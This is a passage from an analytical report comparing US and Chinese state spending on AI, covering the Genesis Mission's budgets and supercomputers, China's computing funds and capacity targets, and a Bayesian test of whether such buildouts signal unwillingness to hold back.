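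On 8 October the Department of Energy added six small Phase I projects and 12 larger Phase II projects, bringing the first-year cohort to 297. The Phase II awards total $159 million, or about $13 million each, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). Graham (2026) reported in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* that the department also announced $96 million for early-career researchers that day.

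These awards probably came mostly out of existing research budgets. The Office of Science, which made the Phase II awards, received $8.25 billion for 2026, only $10 million more than the year before. Unless the $150 million covered a large share of the awards, the department must have paid for them by spending less on something else.

For fiscal year 2027, the administration requested a much larger sum, $1.2 billion, for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which oversees the mission. Two accounts agree that this money would be moved from another purpose but disagree about which one. Zhang (2026), in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*, traced it to funds that Congress had already granted for hydrogen projects under the 2021 infrastructure act. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026)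 describes it as money reallocated from the Office of Science. Zhang's account fits better with the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development*, which lists $4.7 billion in the request as transfers of unspent infrastructure money.

According to the committee's budget tables, the new office would have gained $1.2 billion while the Office of Science lost $1.11 billion, so spending on all the department's science offices would have risen by $116 million.

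Similarly, the department's AI spending outside the new office would shrink under the 2027 request. The department requested $1.97 billion for AI in total, 122% more than the year before, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Winners and Losers in the President’s FY2027 Dept. of Energy Budget Request*. That increase implies about $890 million in 2026, when the new office had no budget. Excluding the office, the 2027 figure is about $770 million.

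Congress did not accept the plan. The House bill included no money for the new office and raised funding for the Office of Science to $8.53 billion. In November, Senate appropriators proposed capping Genesis work across three offices at about $467.8 million, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). Neither bill has become law, and the department is operating at 2026 funding levels until 11 December.

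Legislators objected to a new office and to cuts in the old one, but there is no sign that they wanted less AI, so this refusal should not be read as restraint. *Takeaways from the House Energy-Water spending bill* (Picon, 2026) says the House bill would make the department more focused on nuclear weapons, AI and computing than ever. The bill would also raise the budget of the programme that runs the Office of Science's supercomputers by $59 million.

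The largest figure came in July, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that the government would spend $5 billion on AI for science. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported that the money would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, and that Kratsios expected total federal research funding to fall in 2027. About 15 agencies have now joined the mission. Companies have pledged another $2.5 billion, mostly in computing time, access to models, and tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill their customers. These contributions are new to the government but hard to value, because giving away access to a model usually costs a company less than it would charge.

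| Sum | Purpose | Status in early December 2026 | New public money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million | AI partnerships between laboratories and companies | Committed in the 2025 budget law | Yes |
| $293 million | Call for research projects | First 278 projects selected | Probably little of it |
| $159 million | Twelve Phase II awards | Awards announced | Probably little of it |
| $1.2 billion | New AI and quantum office, 2027 | Requested; both chambers rejected it | No |
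| $467.8 million | Genesis work in three offices, 2027 | Senate draft, a ceiling | Not yet clear |
| Over $5 billion | AI for science at about 15 agencies | Announced | No |
| $2.5 billion | Companies' computing, models and tokens | Announced | No, it is private |

Adding up the column could count some money twice. The Phase II awards may be part of the $293 million funding call, and the Energy Department's own spending may be part of the $5 billion.

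### Whether Genesis is draining other science

If most of the Genesis money is relabelled, other programmes presumably have less, and some physicists say theirs do. According to a company blog post by Almeida (2026), nuclear physicists at the national laboratories learned in March 2026 that their programme budgets for the year would fall by about a third. Congress had kept funding roughly steady, so Almeida blamed the department's leaders for moving the money to Genesis, which Almeida says needed $320 million.

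Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and the mission's director, disputes this. In an interview for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), he pushed back on reports that his office was diverting research funds. But he told Wilkinson that a lack of funding was keeping the mission from having the impact it should, and he has spent months asking Congress for more.

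Public budget tables can't settle the matter for 2026. Congress raised nuclear physics funding from $826 million to $866 million that year, so the department must have made any cut itself, after the appropriation. The two sides may also be classifying the same money differently. One Phase II award went to an MIT-led team that will use AI in calculations about fundamental particles. An official could fairly count that as physics funding, while a physicist whose own grant had ended would count it as AI funding.

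The physicists' complaint is easier to check for 2027, and they have a strong case. The administration proposed to cut biological and environmental research by 54%, basic energy sciences by 20% and nuclear physics by 9%. The Energy Sciences Coalition (2026), which represents scientists in universities, industry and the laboratories, urged Congress to reject the cut to the Office of Science and appropriate $9.5 billion instead. The American Institute of Physics reported that Deborah Ross, the senior Democrat on the House energy subcommittee, had welcomed the mission but warned that funding cuts and dismissals of scientists would damage it.

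A government that takes money from climate research to pay for AI evidently cares more about AI, and it accepts political damage to do so. But this relabelled money adds much less to the country's total effort than the headline sum would if it were new funding.

### The supercomputers and who owns them

Three new machines are central to the mission's computing plans. Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, is a joint project with the chipmaker AMD. The Department of Energy's *DOE Genesis Mission Launched* (2026) describes Equinox and Solstice, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, as partnerships with Oracle and Nvidia. The laboratories planned to deploy Lux and Equinox in 2026. The department's timeline includes two more machines, Discovery at Oak Ridge and Doudna at the department's computing center in Berkeley.

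Solstice is by far the largest of the three. When Nvidia announced the Argonne machines in October 2025, it planned 100,000 Blackwell chips for Solstice and 10,000 for Equinox. At the usual rate of about 2.5 H100s per Blackwell chip, Solstice would be equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, a quarter of the estimate for Stargate's Abilene site.

A comparison by power gives a similar result. *Genesis Mission* (Myshatyn, 2026), a briefing on the programme, puts the combined power of the department's supercomputers at about 230 megawatts. Abilene's chips and other computing equipment can draw 824 megawatts. The briefing also puts the combined speed of the department's machines at more than 4 zettaFLOPs, or 4 billion trillion calculations a second, at the low precision that AI uses. That total probably includes machines not yet running, since Nvidia's figures for Solstice and Equinox would account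 for more than half of it.

The department does own some of the world's best computers for conventional science. In November 2025, its El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora machines held the top three places in the TOP500, the standard ranking of supercomputers. But that ranking measures high-precision arithmetic, which matters much more for simulating a nuclear explosion or the climate than for training a language model.

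Companies seem likely to own much of the hardware in the new machines, while the government provides the site and some of the running costs. In 2025 an Energy Department official said that under the arrangement with AMD, companies supply the hardware and the capital, the department hosts the machines, and both sides share the computing power. For Equinox and Solstice, the Department of Energy's *Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum FY 2027 Congressional Justification* cites a "public-private partnership model". The rejected $1.2 billion would have paid for running the three machines, upgrading the laboratories around them and work on quantum computers. The size of Solstice is therefore a poor guide to how much public money the government has put into AI.

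### Frontier training or applied science

The order would allow the department to train very large models. The platform must support "large-scale model training", and Solstice would have been among the world's most powerful AI machines if it had been running in 2024. However, the models the order calls for are specific to scientific fields. In 2024, a congressional commission had proposed a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Trump's order repeated the comparison but did not adopt that goal.

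The Phase II awards are a good guide to what the mission does in practice. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, will build a computer model of its experimental fusion device to plan how to operate the device. A team at the University of California San Diego will enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold to train models for engineering crops and microbes. Other teams will work on geothermal reservoirs, rare-earth extraction, enzymes and chips that survive in space. Some of these projects involve training models, but the models are specialised.

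For general AI, the government is mostly a customer. Award winners get "advanced AI models and software made available through industry partners", and the company pledges are largely for the same things. The November 2025 launch page listed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among the collaborators, so the developers of the strongest models were supplying the mission from the beginning.

In August 2026 the Department of Energy invited applications for a Genesis Open Models Initiative, which its *The Genesis Mission* (2025) lists among its funding news. The name suggests models that anyone can download and adapt. These could be small scientific models or large general ones, and the initiative would be a frontier project only if it produced a very large one.

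The mission also has a military side. The order covers national security sites and weapons production plants. Laboratories of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear warheads, lead some of the projects. Using AI to design or maintain weapons could worry Beijing more than a better chatbot would. But restraint here would apply to how AI is used, since the department can do this work with existing models.

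It is too early to look for many scientific results, because most of the research teams were selected only in July. The Department of Energy's *One Year of the Genesis Mission* describes a year spent "building the capabilities, partnerships, and national community" that the mission needs. About 70 organisations have joined the mission's consortium. The official goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade (Department of Energy, 2025), but that is difficult to measure. IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis from a think tank that supports the mission, recommends that the department offer quantifiable outcomes and that Congress insist on concrete goals.

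### The cost beside the Manhattan Project and Abilene

The Manhattan Project had cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945, or roughly $35 billion in today's dollars. The army took charge of it in the summer of 1942, so it cost an average of about $10 billion a year in today's dollars. The table compares this with three measures of the Genesis Mission and with the increase in Abilene's estimated value in 2026.

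| Programme | Yearly cost in today's dollars | Compared with the Manhattan Project's average |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942 to 1945 | About $10 billion | 100% |
| Genesis, Senate draft for 2027 | $0.47 billion | 5% |
| AI and quantum office, request for 2027 | $1.2 billion | 12% |
| All Energy Department AI, request for 2027 | $1.97 billion | 20% |
| Stargate's Abilene site, 2026 | About $23 billion | 230% |

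The $5 billion pledge doesn't fit in the table because it has no clear time period. If the agencies spent it all in one year, they would reach half of the Manhattan Project's average annual spending, mostly with money they already had for research.

Adjusting only for inflation also understates the gap, because the American economy was much smaller in the 1940s. In its most expensive year, the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of national output. The same share today would be well over $100 billion, more than 200 times the Senate's figure.

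More than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's money went to the plants at Oak Ridge and at Hanford, in Washington State, which produced the uranium and plutonium. About 4% went to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs. The nearest equivalent to those plants in AI is the data center, and private companies build nearly all of the large ones. The Abilene data center alone has cost an estimated $31 billion, almost as much as the whole Manhattan Project. The American AI effort is therefore on the scale that Trump's comparison suggests, but the Genesis Mission is a very small part of it.

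### How much the words and the money count

The order's language is some evidence against restraint. A government that wanted to persuade Beijing it might slow down would have had good reason not to announce a race for dominance, and it would have lost nothing by leaving the phrase out.

I would not put much weight on the comparison, though, because American officials also talk this way to get money. Gil needs Congress to fund the mission for a decade. *The Genesis Mission*, a summary by the consultancy Everglade, reports that Senators Mike Lee and Mark Warner discussed competition with China when they talked about writing the mission into law. A cautious administration seeking votes for fusion research might well have made the same comparison. In its budget request to Congress, the *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the Department of Energy used more modest language and called its 2027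 spending an "initial, targeted commitment".

The spending is better evidence than the order's wording of what the government is doing. The administration has moved existing research money towards AI, and Congress has so far declined to pay for anything close to a new Manhattan Project. An observer in Beijing who took the order literally would expect a secret federal programme to build the strongest AI, but nothing in the budget supports that.

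The spending is weak evidence for or against restraint. A government willing to hold back on frontier AI could still want better enzymes and cheaper nuclear plants, so funding them does not show that it is racing. The small budget does not show caution either, because a government that meant to race could leave the most expensive work to OpenAI and its competitors, as this one has.

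## Measuring China's state funds and computing networks

In China, the central government chooses locations and sets targets, state funds and banks supply capital, local governments offer subsidies, and state-owned and private companies build most of the data centers. The country has no single programme like Stargate or the Genesis Mission.

The largest official figure, 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) between 2026 and 2030, is a forecast of investment from all sources. The total is larger than Stargate's, but perhaps a third of it will come from the state and the companies it controls. China also gets less computing for its money, because US export rules keep out the best chips and Chinese factories can't make enough of their own. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China.

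### How the Chinese state takes part

Most customers for computing are in China's eastern cities, while the west and north have cheap land, wind and sunshine. In 2022 the government launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing" to move computing work closer to the power supply. The program now has eight national hubs, ten clusters of data centers, and three zones where officials plan computing and electricity together. By naming hubs, officials tell companies where to expect land, power and fast connections for large data centers, but the designation itself does not fund construction. More than 70 data links now join the hubs to the main regions, and a national platform offers computing from over 200 providers, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026).

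The national semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund, buys shares in chipmakers and their suppliers. Its third phase, registered in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $50 billion) from the finance ministry, state banks and other state investors. In January 2025 it became the main investor in a separate AI fund of 60 billion yuan, so adding the two totals counts much of the AI fund's money twice. Both figures are upper limits because investors pay in gradually. The money mostly goes to companies that make chips or AI products and reaches data centers only indirectly.

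State banks lend on a larger scale. Bank of China promised in January 2025 to provide at least 1 trillion yuan over five years to companies in the AI supply chain. Much of that is credit, which borrowers must repay, so the subsidy is only what they save compared with an ordinary loan. Adding bank promises to investment totals also counts money twice, because a company that borrows to build a data center counts the data center as its own investment.

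Huxiu's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026), a Chinese article that warns of a computing bubble, reports that local governments give construction grants and "compute vouchers", which cover part of a customer's bill for renting chips. Towns and counties compete hard for data center projects, and Chen (2026), in *Backlash vs boom*, found some of them winning investments from major cities. In Georgia and Texas, by contrast, voters have turned against data centers.

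The state also builds data centers through its telecom companies, such as China Mobile and China Telecom. These companies held most of the market in the 2010s and still own a third of the country's data-center capacity, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), a building-by-building count by the research firm SemiAnalysis. They sell shares to the public and rent space to customers, but the government controls them and can tell them what to build.

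### Three sums that overlap

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that Beijing was drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of AI data centers. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, was leading the work. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) reports that state telecom companies would operate most of the network, government debt would help pay for it, and domestic suppliers would provide at least 80% of the core technology, including the AI chips. The Business Times' *China prepares two trillion yuan plan to fund nationwide AI build-out* (2026) also describes the plan as a draft. Bloomberg's sources were unnamed, so the plan did not yet count as reaching even the first of the four stages.

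The NDRC announced a larger figure on 31 July. Its spokesperson, Jiang Yi, said that computing networks should receive 4 trillion yuan in "new direct investment" between 2026 and 2030, and that computing relies mainly on enterprise investment, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). In September the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a third figure, 3.8 trillion yuan for information infrastructure by the end of 2030, which China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) converts to $566 billion.

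The true total is probably much closer to the NDRC's $589 billion than to the sum of the three, about $1.45 trillion. The June draft and the July forecast come from the same agency and cover the same five years and kind of network, so the 2 trillion yuan is most likely part of the 4 trillion.

The ministry's total is smaller than the NDRC's, even though "information infrastructure" normally includes mobile and fibre networks as well as computing, and the NDRC lists those networks separately. The ministry's figure must therefore leave out much of the computing that the NDRC includes, perhaps because the ministry's plan covers only the communications industry. A data center that China Mobile builds could appear in all three totals.

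Spending on the power grid can also be confused with spending on AI. Everlyn and colleagues report that China's grid companies plan to invest 5 trillion yuan over the same period, 40% more than in the previous plan. Data centers will benefit, but so will factories, homes and electric cars, and nobody has published how much of the investment is for AI.

### A target of four times what?

The ministry also set a target of 9,800 EFLOPS of "intelligent computing" by 2030, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). Intelligent computing is the Chinese term for AI computing, and one EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second.

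News reports called this a fourfold increase, which is correct when measured from the NDRC's count of 2,450 EFLOPS at the end of July, reported in ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026). But five-year plans normally start from the end of the previous plan. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives the figure for the end of 2025 as 1,590 EFLOPS, which makes the target more than a sixfold increase.

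By either measure, the target is modest. Capacity had reached 2,592 EFLOPS by the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026). That was about 400 more than at the end of June. If China added the same amount every quarter, it would have about 9,500 EFLOPS at the end of 2030. Meeting the target requires growth of about 37% a year from here, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has more than tripled every year since 2022. If the world kept growing at close to that pace and China only met its target, China's share would become very small. Chinese planners probably expect to exceed the target.

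An EFLOPS figure also means little without the precision of the arithmetic, because AI chips do 8-bit calculations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and 32-bit calculations much more slowly than either. According to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), the government aimed for 300 EFLOPS at 32-bit precision in 2025 under "Eastern Data, Western Computing". The 1,590 EFLOPS figure for that year is about five times this goal, but the two are directly comparable only if they use the same precision.

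News reports of the 2026 figures usually omit the numerical precision. The reported 2,592 EFLOPS equals about 2.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit calculations, which Chinese statistics commonly use, but only 1.3 million if it refers to 8-bit calculations.

An independent count favours the higher number. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an attempt in April 2026 to count every chip China had obtained, gives these estimates in H100-equivalents:

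- 904,000 from chips made by Chinese companies, more than three-quarters of it from Huawei
- about 460,000 from foreign chips bought legally
- about 452,000 from smuggled chips, with a very wide margin of error
- about 1,026,000 from chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries

The first three add up to 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China. The official count for March 2026 was 1,882 EFLOPS, which is 1.9 million H100-equivalents if measured at 16-bit precision. The match could be partly luck, since ChinaTalk's range is wide and it is unclear whether officials count smuggled chips. It still makes it much more likely that the official figures use 16-bit precision, which would put the 2030 target at about 10 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI's seven original Stargate sites would hold about twice that if the partners finish them.

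### How much of the money is the state's

Jiang says investment comes mainly from enterprises, but these can include state-owned companies such as China Mobile, so the remark doesn't show that most of the money is private. There is no official split between state-owned and private investors, but three pieces of evidence limit what it could be.

The state telecom companies own a third of existing capacity. If they also made a third of the new investment, they would spend 1.3 trillion yuan. If the government carried out the June draft in full and the NDRC's forecast included all 2 trillion yuan, the state network would make up half the forecast total.

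Private spending suggests the opposite. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together invested $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than double the amount a year earlier, according to Everlyn and colleagues. At that pace they would spend $80 billion a year, enough to account for two-thirds of the NDRC's forecast, which averages about $118 billion a year. Some of their money goes abroad or to other things, but the total excludes ByteDance, TikTok's owner, which SemiAnalysis considers the largest spender.

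A third is therefore a reasonable central estimate for the state's share, and half is probably near the upper limit. Those shares come to roughly $40 billion to $60 billion a year from bodies the Chinese government owns or controls. Grants and other spending from government budgets are only part of this, and likely a small part.

This is still far more than the US government spends. The US Energy Department requested $1.97 billion for all its AI work in 2027, so the Chinese state's share is at least 20 times as large. The Chinese government controls its country's buildout more directly than the US government controls Stargate, so Chinese spending is better evidence of what the government wants, though the telecom companies can expect rent in return.

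### From blueprint to running chips

SemiAnalysis counts more than 24 GW of data-center capacity in China, about 20 GW of further projects with opening dates, and another 30 GW that companies or governments have only announced. These figures cover all data centers, including those that host ordinary websites and company records. China's 2.6 million H100-equivalents would need around 4 to 6 GW, depending on how efficient the chips are.

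| Stage | Examples in China |
|---|---|
| Not yet announced | The 2 trillion yuan draft, as of June 2026 |
| Announced | The target of 9,800 EFLOPS; about 30 GW of projects without dates |
| Committed | 1.3 GW of large orders that two landlords, GDS and VNET, signed in the first half of 2026 |
| Under construction | Part of the 20 GW with dates, such as the sixth building at Huawei's Horinger site |
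| Running | Part of the 24 GW already built, such as Horinger's first three working buildings |

The NDRC's 4 trillion yuan is a forecast that includes both data centers already being built in 2026 and others that nobody has designed yet, so it doesn't fit into any one row.

Local figures often combine projects at different stages without making that clear. Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, has 12.5 GW of "operating and planned" capacity, according to Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026), but only about a tenth of that, 1.2 GW, was online in 2025. Local governments and companies also proposed 128 AI computing projects worth more than 430 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2025. At that rate, a year's proposals would total about 1.7 trillion yuan, more than twice the yearly average in the NDRC's forecast, so planners evidently don't expect all of these projects to go ahead.

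Huawei's site at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, is a rare case that outsiders can follow from start to finish. Workers began clearing land in October 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the first building was running by June 2025, the second by May 2026 and the third by August, when the site reached 170 MW of IT power and computing capacity equal to 81,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects a fourth building to start in December and a fifth in early 2028.

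That is no faster than Abilene, where land clearing began seven months later and six buildings were running by September 2026. SemiAnalysis finds that Chinese builders routinely finish 100 MW facilities in under a year, and they face few of the power shortages and protests that delay American sites. One of Horinger's buildings was almost structurally complete in February 2025 but took another 15 months to start running. Satellite images can't show whether the delay was due to a lack of chips, cooling equipment or customers.

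All such estimates are rough. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds because so little information is public, and SemiAnalysis found that published estimates of China's data-center capacity differed by a factor of 15. Electricity forecasts don't resolve the uncertainty either. China Daily's *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030* (2026) cites a forecast from an industry report that Chinese data centers will use 774 terawatt-hours in 2030. That is an average of 88 GW, more than all the capacity SemiAnalysis lists as built, scheduled or announced.

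### Idle centers beside a shortage

Much of China's installed computing capacity is idle. The research arm of Inspur, a Chinese server maker, estimates that AI computing centers use about 30% of their capacity on average. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, found that customers used 1.4 billion of the 3.8 billion card-hours (one AI chip available for one hour) on offer in 2025, or 36.8%.

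The institute's figure seems to cover only part of the country's computing capacity. A chip available all year supplies 8,760 card-hours, so 3.8 billion card-hours is the supply from about 430,000 chips. ChinaTalk's list of chips that China bought legally or made itself totals more than four million by early 2026. The stock was smaller in 2025, but not by a factor of ten. The statistic most likely leaves out the chips that Alibaba, ByteDance and other large companies keep for themselves, which are also the busiest. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, says hardly any cards in its cloud servers are idle.

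"Utilisation" can also mean at least five things, as Guancha's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026) points out: the share of racks with equipment in them, the share of machines switched on, how hard the chips work, how much of that work advances a training run, or how much of it earns money. Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud puts the figure at 30%, because chips carry a load about half the time and then deliver about 60% of their rated speed. On that account, inefficient software and networks explain the low figure, along with a lack of customers. Guancha also doubts a widely repeated JPMorgan estimate that up to 80% of Chinese data centers may be idle, since it lumps AI centers together with all other kinds.

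Even so, some computing capacity is being wasted. Guancha cites a center in a western city that has about a thousand chips and costs more than 30 million yuan a year to run. Equipment fills less than half of its racks, and the installed servers are less than 30% used. Huxiu describes a new facility in the west with room for 100,000 domestic chips, where less than 20% of the racks are in use.

Huxiu blames the way local officials earn promotion. Their superiors judge them on investment, the number of racks and theoretical computing power, and a center can deliver all three without any customers. AI appears in the current five-year plans of 119 of China's 293 prefecture-level cities. One county in Shandong planned a 1.5 billion yuan computing center.

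Meanwhile, Huxiu reports that leading platforms use 90% to 95% of their capacity and have orders until 2028. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) attributes the imbalance to incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak coordination between suppliers and customers. *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports that the telecom executive Zheng Zheng gave similar reasons at a conference in Shanghai in November, adding that customers are in places that lack power rather than where it is cheap.

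The NDRC has responded with tighter rules on where companies may build large data centers. The rules are meant to stop wasteful projects and fill existing data centers, so they aren't an example of restraint.

### What the chip supply allows

For the most advanced work, China lacks chips more than buildings. Huxiu reports that SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, can make about 2.6 million AI chips a year, while demand for domestic AI chips exceeds 4.2 million. That leaves a gap of almost 40%.

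The gap with the United States is much larger, because Chinese chips are also weaker. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that the figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked memory placed beside the processor, and Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026. Chinese memory makers should narrow the gap to 11 times by 2028. But Epoch AI expects Nvidia to get about nine times as much computation out of each gigabyte by then, so the extra memory will help Huawei less than it seems.

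Foreign chips could quickly ease the limit. Exports of three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more AI computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the January 2026 US rule could permit up to a million, but Beijing has placed few orders.

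The 80% rule in the June draft would require the network to use mostly domestic chips, so it could grow only as fast as domestic factories' output, however many trillions of yuan the government borrows. Domestic chip supply already constrains DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers. It plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a new data center in Inner Mongolia, but the timing depends on how many Huawei can make, according to TechNode (2026). Epoch AI's projection for Horinger implies that each of these chips has about half the computing power of an H100. DeepSeek's 160,000 would then equal about 80,000 H100s, less than a tenth of Abilene's capacity.

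### What the capacity is for

Chinese officials mostly describe the buildout as economic policy. The NDRC presents the six national networks, including computing, as a way to expand domestic demand and stabilise growth. The industry ministry talks about making computing cheaper for small firms, which could rent it from "computing supermarkets". An analyst quoted in Global Times' *China’s top industry regulator issues guidelines to chart AI and digital infrastructure* (2026) expects better infrastructure to lower the cost of AI and speed up its use in industry. China Daily's *Nation's AI rise seen boosting intelligent computing power* (2026) links growing demand for computing power to AI agents and the modernisation of manufacturing.

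These descriptions are easy for officials to give, but some physical evidence supports them. Liu Wenqiang, vice president of a research center that helps organise China's main computing conference, expects inference (running finished models) to take up 85% of AI computing by 2030. DeepSeek wants its Huawei chips for inference and has no current plans to train on them. Hundreds of scattered, half-used local centers would also be of little use for training a frontier model, because that training requires closely connected chips.

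The 80% rule is consistent with this. Chinese developers prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, as Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains. A network meant mainly to train the strongest possible models as soon as possible would therefore use as many Nvidia chips as it could get, so the draft looks more like a plan to give Huawei a guaranteed market.

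If 15% of the 2030 total went to training, that would still be about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, 50% more than Abilene has today. That may be far less than a frontier project uses by 2030, and many developers would have to share it. But 52 Chinese facilities already have more than 10,000 AI chips each, up from 42 large clusters at the end of 2025, and the government wants clusters of 100,000. Chips bought for inference can usually train models too. ByteDance rents nearly all of its data-center space, which is about a fifth of the capacity delivered in China, so private developers could do frontier work in buildings the state paid for.

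Inference takes up a large share of computing power outside China too. According to Epoch AI, most AI computing power in the United States also probably goes to something other than the leading laboratories' work. China's buildout seems mainly intended for industrial use, with some frontier capacity.

### China and the United States in like units

Depending on the measure, China appears to be slightly ahead of the United States or far behind it.

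| Measure | United States | China | US figure divided by China's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-known headline sums | $500 billion (Stargate) | $589 billion (NDRC forecast) | 0.85 |
| Power of all data centers, end of 2026 | 56 GW | Over 24 GW | 2.3 |
| Investment per year | Over $650 billion (five companies, 2026) | About $118 billion (average, 2026 to 2030) | 5.5 |
| Share of the world's AI computing power since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | 7 |

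The first row is the most misleading because it compares one company's announced project with a forecast for an entire country. Using the triple-counted $1.45 trillion would make China's figure almost three times the American one. The third row is a better comparison, though the American figure includes spending abroad and leaves out OpenAI and Oracle, and Chinese investment in 2026 may be below the five-year average.

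The choice of exchange rate adds another distortion. These reports all use rates between 6.7 and 6.8 yuan to the dollar, so the differences among them hardly matter. Economists often convert at purchasing power parity instead, a rate that reflects what money buys in each country. At that rate, about 3.5 yuan to the dollar, the NDRC's 4 trillion yuan becomes more than $1.1 trillion. Purchasing power parity is a fair way to value concrete and construction labor, which are cheap in China. It exaggerates what China can spend on chips, the largest cost in an AI data center, because imported chips are priced in dollars and domestic ones deliver less performance for the money.

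A dollar spent at Abilene buys about two and a half times as much computing power as a dollar spent at Horinger. Epoch AI's estimates for both sites work out to about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, but Abilene has about 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt and Horinger has fewer than 500. Epoch AI probably assumes similar costs per gigawatt in both countries, so the true difference in price could be smaller if Huawei pays less for land, labour and its own chips.

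This also explains most of the gap between the second and fourth rows. The United States has 2.3 times as much data-center power as China. If American sites typically got 2.5 times as much computing from each gigawatt, the US lead in computing would be nearly six to one, close to Epoch AI's figure of seven to one. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* finds the same effect in Epoch AI's data on chip ownership, where China holds about 11% of AI computing capacity measured in gigawatts but about 5% in H100-equivalents. The ownership data leave out most of China's smaller chipmakers, so China's share in H100-equivalents is probably closer to 10% than 5%.

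Chinese companies can also use more computing than China contains. If ChinaTalk is right that they rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad, counting those chips as Chinese would cut the American lead from about sevenfold to about fivefold. But the rented chips are the least secure part of China's supply, because the US rule of November 2026 restricts such rentals.

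## Judging whether a government willing to hold back would have built the same

A compute buildout is evidence that a government is unwilling to hold back only if a willing government would probably have built less. The United States and China are both adding computing capacity at a pace that is hard to reconcile with their talk of caution. But companies in both countries have customers for AI, local officials want investment, and neither government wants to depend on its rival's technology. Those reasons would move a cautious government almost as much as a racing one, so the buildouts are weak evidence of what either would do if the other offered to slow down.

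### Bayes' rule applied to a buildout

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a belief given new evidence. It uses the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence (the prior), the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is false.

A government is "willing" here if it would hold back on frontier AI if its rival did the same. An observer might start with a probability of 0.30 that a particular government is willing, and think that a willing government had a 0.85 chance of building on a national scale anyway, compared with 0.98 for an unwilling one. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

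Now imagine 1,000 governments in this position. Of the 300 willing ones, 255 build. Of the 700 unwilling ones, 686 build. That makes 941 builders, and 255 of them, or 27%, are willing. As a formula:

(0.30 × 0.85) / (0.30 × 0.85 + 0.70 × 0.98) = 0.255 / 0.941 ≈ 0.27

So after learning of the buildout, the observer should lower 0.30 to about 0.27.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other, here 0.85 / 0.98, or 0.87. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 would leave the belief unchanged. The prior odds are 0.30 to 0.70, or 0.43, and multiplying them by 0.87 gives 0.37, which is again a probability of 0.27.

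The table applies the rule to three possible observations, each starting from 0.30.

| Observation | Chance if willing | Chance if unwilling | Likelihood ratio | 0.30 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An open national buildout | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| A secret state complex for frontier training | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| No national buildout | 0.15 | 0.02 | 7.5 | 0.76 |

The size of a buildout, in dollars or gigawatts, is evidence against a government's willingness to hold back only if willing governments are less likely than unwilling ones to build on that scale.

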